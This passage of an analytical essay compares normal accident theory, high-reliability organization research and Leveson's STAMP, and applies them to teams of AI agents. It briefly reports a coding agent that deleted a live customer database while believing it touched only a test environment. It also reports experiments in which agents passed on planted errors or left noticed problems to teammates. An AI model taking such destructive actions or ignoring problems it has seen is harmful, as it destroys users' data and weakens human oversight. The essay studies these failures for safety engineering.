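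Experiments with planted errors show what happens once an error exists, but they don't measure how often agents produce one. A team that spreads every error it receives but receives only one a year may do less harm than a team that stops most errors but produces hundreds. The experiments also had no real consequences. No patient went untreated when a sepsis program failed, and no doctor was there to question its decision. The results therefore can't show how often a real team of agents would hurt someone.

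Xie and colleagues' software can also replay old message logs and reconstruct where a claim started, which agents relied on it and where someone corrected it. A company could use it on its own logs to trace errors that arose in ordinary work. This would give a direct estimate of *m* and show whether the company's checks keep *m* well below 1 or only just below it.

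## Critics, rivals and tests of normal accident theory

Several of the cases above fit Perrow's theory only after some argument about what counts as a failure or what somebody should have foreseen. Safety researchers have argued about these points since the 1980s. Some also doubt that complex, tightly coupled systems must have serious accidents, because a few organizations seem to have run such systems for decades with hardly any.

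### Organizations that rarely fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organizations with much better safety records than Perrow's theory seemed to allow. They chose American aircraft carriers, the US air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Roberts suggested a rough test, by which an organization counts as a high-reliability organization if it could have had a catastrophe on tens of thousands of occasions and didn't.

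In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) describe flight operations at sea as the most extreme activity they studied. Nobody on or off the ship knows every task in this complex work, so the crew divide it among smaller groups. An aircraft carrier has a steep hierarchy on paper, and Rochlin and colleagues expected it to run on formal orders, but its day-to-day flexibility surprised them. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

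This was the group's answer to Perrow's claim that no organization can combine central control with local discretion. The hierarchy runs the routine work, and in a crisis decisions move to the people who understand the problem. In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld reduced the findings to five practices, which the AI researcher Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarizes:

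- **Preoccupation with failure.** Staff report every mistake, study near misses, and treat a quiet period as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough.
- **Reluctance to simplify.** People with different training propose rival explanations of the same event and challenge one another's.
- **Sensitivity to operations.** A small group always watches the whole system and asks whether the known causes explain its behavior.
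- **Commitment to resilience.** Teams rehearse surprises and practice combining familiar procedures in new ways.
- **Deference to expertise.** Anyone can raise an alarm and halt work, and news of a problem goes to everyone in the hope of reaching the right expert.

Perrow replied in *Accidents, Normal* mainly by pointing to Scott Sagan's research on nuclear weapons, described below. He also conceded that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled had since become simpler or looser, and that nuclear plants might become highly reliable in the same way. But he didn't think that trying harder would be enough without such changes.

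In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), the engineers Leveson, Dulac and colleagues object to how the Berkeley group chose its cases. Researchers who study only organizations with good safety records can't tell whether those organizations' practices produced the records, because they haven't looked for organizations with the same practices and bad records. Perrow makes the reverse complaint about accident investigators, who blame two conditions they find at a wrecked plant without visiting plants that had both conditions and no accident.

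The organizations were also unusual. La Porte and a colleague, Paula Consolini, wrote that the staff "know almost everything technical about what they are doing" and that the technology changed slowly. The researchers observed carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without major consequences, whereas few businesses can stop work so easily.

Leveson and colleagues raise an objection that is more damaging for both sides, arguing that these systems were not tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits how they interact, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake in time. An aircraft carrier can delay or divert its planes. If that is right, the systems' good records are better evidence for Perrow's advice to loosen the coupling, and they don't show that careful people can make a tightly coupled system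 safe.

### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested normal accident theory and the high-reliability view on a harder case, the US nuclear arsenal. It had never caused an accidental war, so it looked like a success for the high-reliability view. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan examined the Cuban missile crisis, the NORAD warning system, a bomber crash near Thule in Greenland, and a nuclear alert in 1973.

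High-reliability theory did worse. According to Perrow's summary, training was ineffective, the organizations often failed to learn from accidents, and production pressure, "macho" values and the interests of rival groups took priority over safety. Sagan added these rivalries and the limits of human reasoning under uncertainty to Perrow's explanation of accidents.

Two incidents involving Thule show how hard such evidence is to interpret. In November 1961, NORAD and the headquarters of the bomber force lost contact with each other, although they had several supposedly independent lines. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, all the lines ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. Bomber crews across the country started their engines. A B-52 already in the air near Thule then reached the radar station there by radio and confirmed that no attack had taken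 place.

That patrol gave commanders a check that didn't depend on the relay station, but it was also a hazard. In 1968 a B-52 carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule and contaminated the area with plutonium. The United States ended its airborne alert the next day, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*. If a bomb had exploded near the radar station, commanders might have taken the station's sudden silence as a sign of an attack.

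Leveson and colleagues point out that a reader can take Sagan's near misses as proof of either luck or strong defenses. Sagan's evidence still shows that an organization can have a clean record without following the practices that high-reliability researchers credit, so a clean record is poor evidence of those practices.

Hopkins (1999) argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that additions such as group interests and power replace Perrow's theory instead of extending it. This objection is serious because, if rivalry and production pressure explain why the nuclear forces didn't learn, the same pressures could cause accidents in a simple, loosely coupled organization.

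### Vague terms and an open-ended prediction

Hopkins also complains that the theory covers very few accidents, and Perrow's own exclusions support this. The theory would still be valuable if those few were the worst accidents, but Perrow decided that Bhopal, Chernobyl and Challenger were avoidable mistakes. The rival high-reliability theory has a similar problem, because Bourrier (2011) notes in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project* that few organizations fit the label.

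Complexity and coupling are hard to measure. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged them partly by how often each kind of system had accidents, and that "there is no way to avoid this possible circularity." Someone who calls air traffic control loosely coupled because it is safe can't then use its safety as evidence for the theory.

Perrow also gave each industry one position on his chart, although designs within an industry differ. Nuclear plants, for example, differ greatly in how long they can stay safe without an operator. Perrow knew of such differences and described Canadian reactors as reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones, but far less efficient.

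Even a single system's complexity and coupling can change within hours. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, gives the example of Snorre A, a North Sea oil platform. In 2004 gas escaped from a well during a job that the planners had not considered especially complex or dangerous. The crew needed the main power supply to pump heavy mud into the well, but they had shut it down so that it wouldn't ignite the gas. A ship bringing more mud could also have ignited the gas. SINTEF concludes that complexity and coupling are more changeable than Perrow implied.

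Leveson and colleagues compare Perrow's chart with accident rates and find a poor match. Commercial aviation is very safe although Perrow calls it complex and tightly coupled, while mining is dangerous although he rates it much lower. They also say that manufacturing, which Perrow rates as low-risk, includes dangerous oil refineries and chemical plants. But Perrow's chart lists chemical plants separately, among the complex and tightly coupled systems, so their accidents support his theory. Mining isn't a clear counterexample either, because he expects mines to have component failure accidents. A fair test would count only accidents in which failures interacted unexpectedly and compare systems that could do similar harm.

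The word "inevitable" creates a separate difficulty. If accidents happen independently at an average rate of *r* a year, then

chance of no accident in *T* years = e^(−*rT*)

By 2009 the world had gone more than 60 years without an accidental nuclear detonation. If the rate were one detonation every 20 years, the chance of such a record would be 5 percent. At one every thousand years, it would be 94 percent. The record is therefore good evidence against the first rate but almost none against the second. Perrow's claim is consistent with both rates, because any rate above zero eventually leads to an accident.

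The same calculation limits what the optimists can conclude from a good safety record. Leveson and colleagues praise SUBSAFE, a US Navy program that had gone 45 years without losing a submarine through a failure of hull integrity. Even if such losses happened once every 15 years on average, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 45 years.

### Leveson's alternative

Leveson and colleagues think both camps wrongly treat safety as a matter of reliable parts. A system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses, and these can occur even when every part is reliable, meaning that it does what its specification requires.

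The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, is their main example. When its legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors produced a brief false signal, as engineers expected. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and switched off the engines. The craft crashed, although the legs, the software and the engines had met their requirements. A second copy of each would not have prevented the crash. Perrow's definition of an accident requires a failure, so the flash crash of 2010 fits it awkwardly.

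Leveson's method, STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. Engineers first list the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They turn these into constraints, such as "the power must be off when the access door is open." Then they map everyone and everything that can enforce each constraint, from software to a regulator. Each of these controllers has a model of the system's current state and needs feedback to keep it accurate. An accident means that the controllers didn't adequately enforce a constraint, often because a controller's model was wrong. For instance, the lander's software wrongly registered that the craft was already on the ground.

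PocketOS's lost database shows how this differs from Perrow's approach. One constraint would be that no single command may destroy live customer data. The coding agent, the cloud provider's interface, and the people who set up permissions and backups could each have enforced it. The agent later wrote that it had expected to affect only the test environment. If so, its model of the system was wrong. Nothing else blocked the command or preserved a recent copy. An engineer can learn all this without deciding whether the accident was "normal" or whether anyone had foreseen it.

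| Question | Perrow | High-reliability researchers | Leveson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why are some accidents so hard to prevent? | Failures interact in unforeseen ways and leave no time to recover | Organizations neglect training, learning and attention to small problems | Designs don't enforce limits on how the parts behave together |
| Who should decide in an emergency? | Both managers and operators, which he thinks no organization can arrange | Whoever knows most about the problem | Operators, if they can reach a safe state or can see the whole system |
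| What if the system is still too dangerous? | Redesign it, scale it back or abandon it | Improve the organization's practices | Redesign it, and decide openly how much risk to accept |

Leveson and Perrow agree that looser coupling is safer and usually less efficient. They disagree on how much safer engineers can make a system. Perrow thinks added safeguards create new interactions, while Leveson and colleagues reply that duplicate parts are among the least effective safeguards. Replacing a toxic material with a harmless one, or giving two cables plugs that don't fit the same socket, removes a danger without making the system more complex.

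STAMP shares a weakness with Perrow's theory, which is that accidents can't refute it. After almost any accident, an investigator can name a constraint that nobody enforced. As a design method, STAMP depends on engineers thinking of the dangerous states beforehand, and AWS's engineers missed the one that caused their outage. Some of the evidence for the method comes from simulations. In a model of NASA's space exploration program, attempts to speed up development caused so much rework that they shortened the schedule by less than 2 percent, and they made the design much less safe.

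### Counting spills at refineries

Wolf (2001), in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries*, noted that very few researchers had tested Perrow's theory since 1984, and proposed a statistical test. Refineries suit such a test because many companies run similar plants with similar hazards, so researchers don't have to compare different industries, such as mining and aviation.

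In a second paper, *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) examined 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997, measuring reliability by the number of accidental releases of hazardous substances. Wolf found that releases were related to the resources available to a refinery. If the two were unrelated, a link that strong would appear by chance in about one in a hundred such studies. Wolf concluded that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process.

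The title claims more than this result can support. Most releases are probably not normal accidents, since a single worn seal can cause a release. A refinery short of money may also have more worn seals, whatever its coupling. The effect of complexity is also hard to isolate. If every valve leaks once in a hundred years, a plant with 2,000 valves will have twice as many leaks as a plant with 1,000, even if no two failures interact. To test Perrow's central claim, a researcher would have to read the report on each release and count the releases in which several failures combined unexpectedly.

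Wolf's point about budgets is more useful because it implies that coupling is partly a choice managers make every year. When a company brings in AI agents to handle outages, the same software can add slack or reduce it, depending on whether the company keeps its engineers.

### Whether AI agents can follow the same practices

Dietterich argues that in high-risk work, people and AI must together form a high-reliability organization. He wants AI systems to watch for near misses, track the limits of their own expertise, send problems to the right person, and halt operations if the people become careless or overconfident. The US Navy tried something similar with ordinary automation when it adopted high-reliability practices on cruisers with the automated Aegis defense system, after one of them, the Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

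Dietterich says an organization that can't reach this standard shouldn't use the technology. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and caught 234 people with outstanding warrants, but 2,451 other alarms, 91 percent of the total, were false. Staff at an event have time to check each alarm before anyone acts on it, but an officer relying on the same software in a body camera has no time to check when facing someone who may be armed.

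False alarms also complicate the reporting of near misses. Near misses are in some ways easier to report when agents are involved, because software can log everything agents do and agents have no careers to protect. But in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment, some agents noticed a problem and left it to their teammates, so a company would do better to search the logs than to wait for agents to report problems. A company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day might have ten near misses among them. If a monitoring program finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless actions, staff get about 109 reports a day, 92 percent of them false, and need nine hours to read them at five minutes each.

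Deference to expertise is even harder. Agents can mistake an authoritative tone for knowledge, as they did in Xie and colleagues' tests, and a majority can override the one agent that is right. A company can tell its agents in advance whom to consult about what. That helps with familiar problems, but high-reliability organizations try to avoid such fixed reporting lines when something unexpected happens.

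The authority to stop is probably the practice that transfers best. Leveson and colleagues note that a junior sailor on a carrier can call off a landing, which is almost always safe over open sea, but can't order one. At a busy airport, calling off a landing can be dangerous, and pilots who did so have come close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The sailor's limit would also suit an AI agent, which could be allowed to disconnect a system like Knight Capital's router but not to change it. Dietterich's proposal for AI to halt operations likewise works only where stopping is safe.

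Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply system safety to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC* and are skeptical that improving models is enough. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model classifies things.) They consider benchmark scores and alignment tests necessary, but say these measure only one component of a system. One of their examples is a program that American healthcare providers used to find patients who needed extra care. It estimated need from past spending, so it underestimated how ill Black patients were, because less money was spent on them than on equally sick white patients. The developers had worried about bias but didn't see that using spending as the measure would cause it.

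Kroll and colleagues also reject the idea that disasters come from unforeseeable interactions. They think people usually knew of the danger but organizations failed to act, and therefore recommend senior safety staff and rewards for persistent critics. Perrow would answer that the right warning is easy to pick out only afterward. The unread emails at Knight Capital and the unnoticed clash between its old and new code suggest that both views can be true of the same accident.

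A more basic obstacle is that high-reliability organizations know their technology thoroughly and change it slowly. Nobody can fully predict what a large AI model will do, and companies often replace their models within months. The speed of AI agents also makes Roberts's test too easy to pass. Agents that carry out 1,000 risky operations a day would reach 30,000 after a single month without a catastrophe. But agents that caused a catastrophe every ten days on average would still have a 5 percent chance of going a month without one. Much of the record also stops applying when the company switches to a new model.
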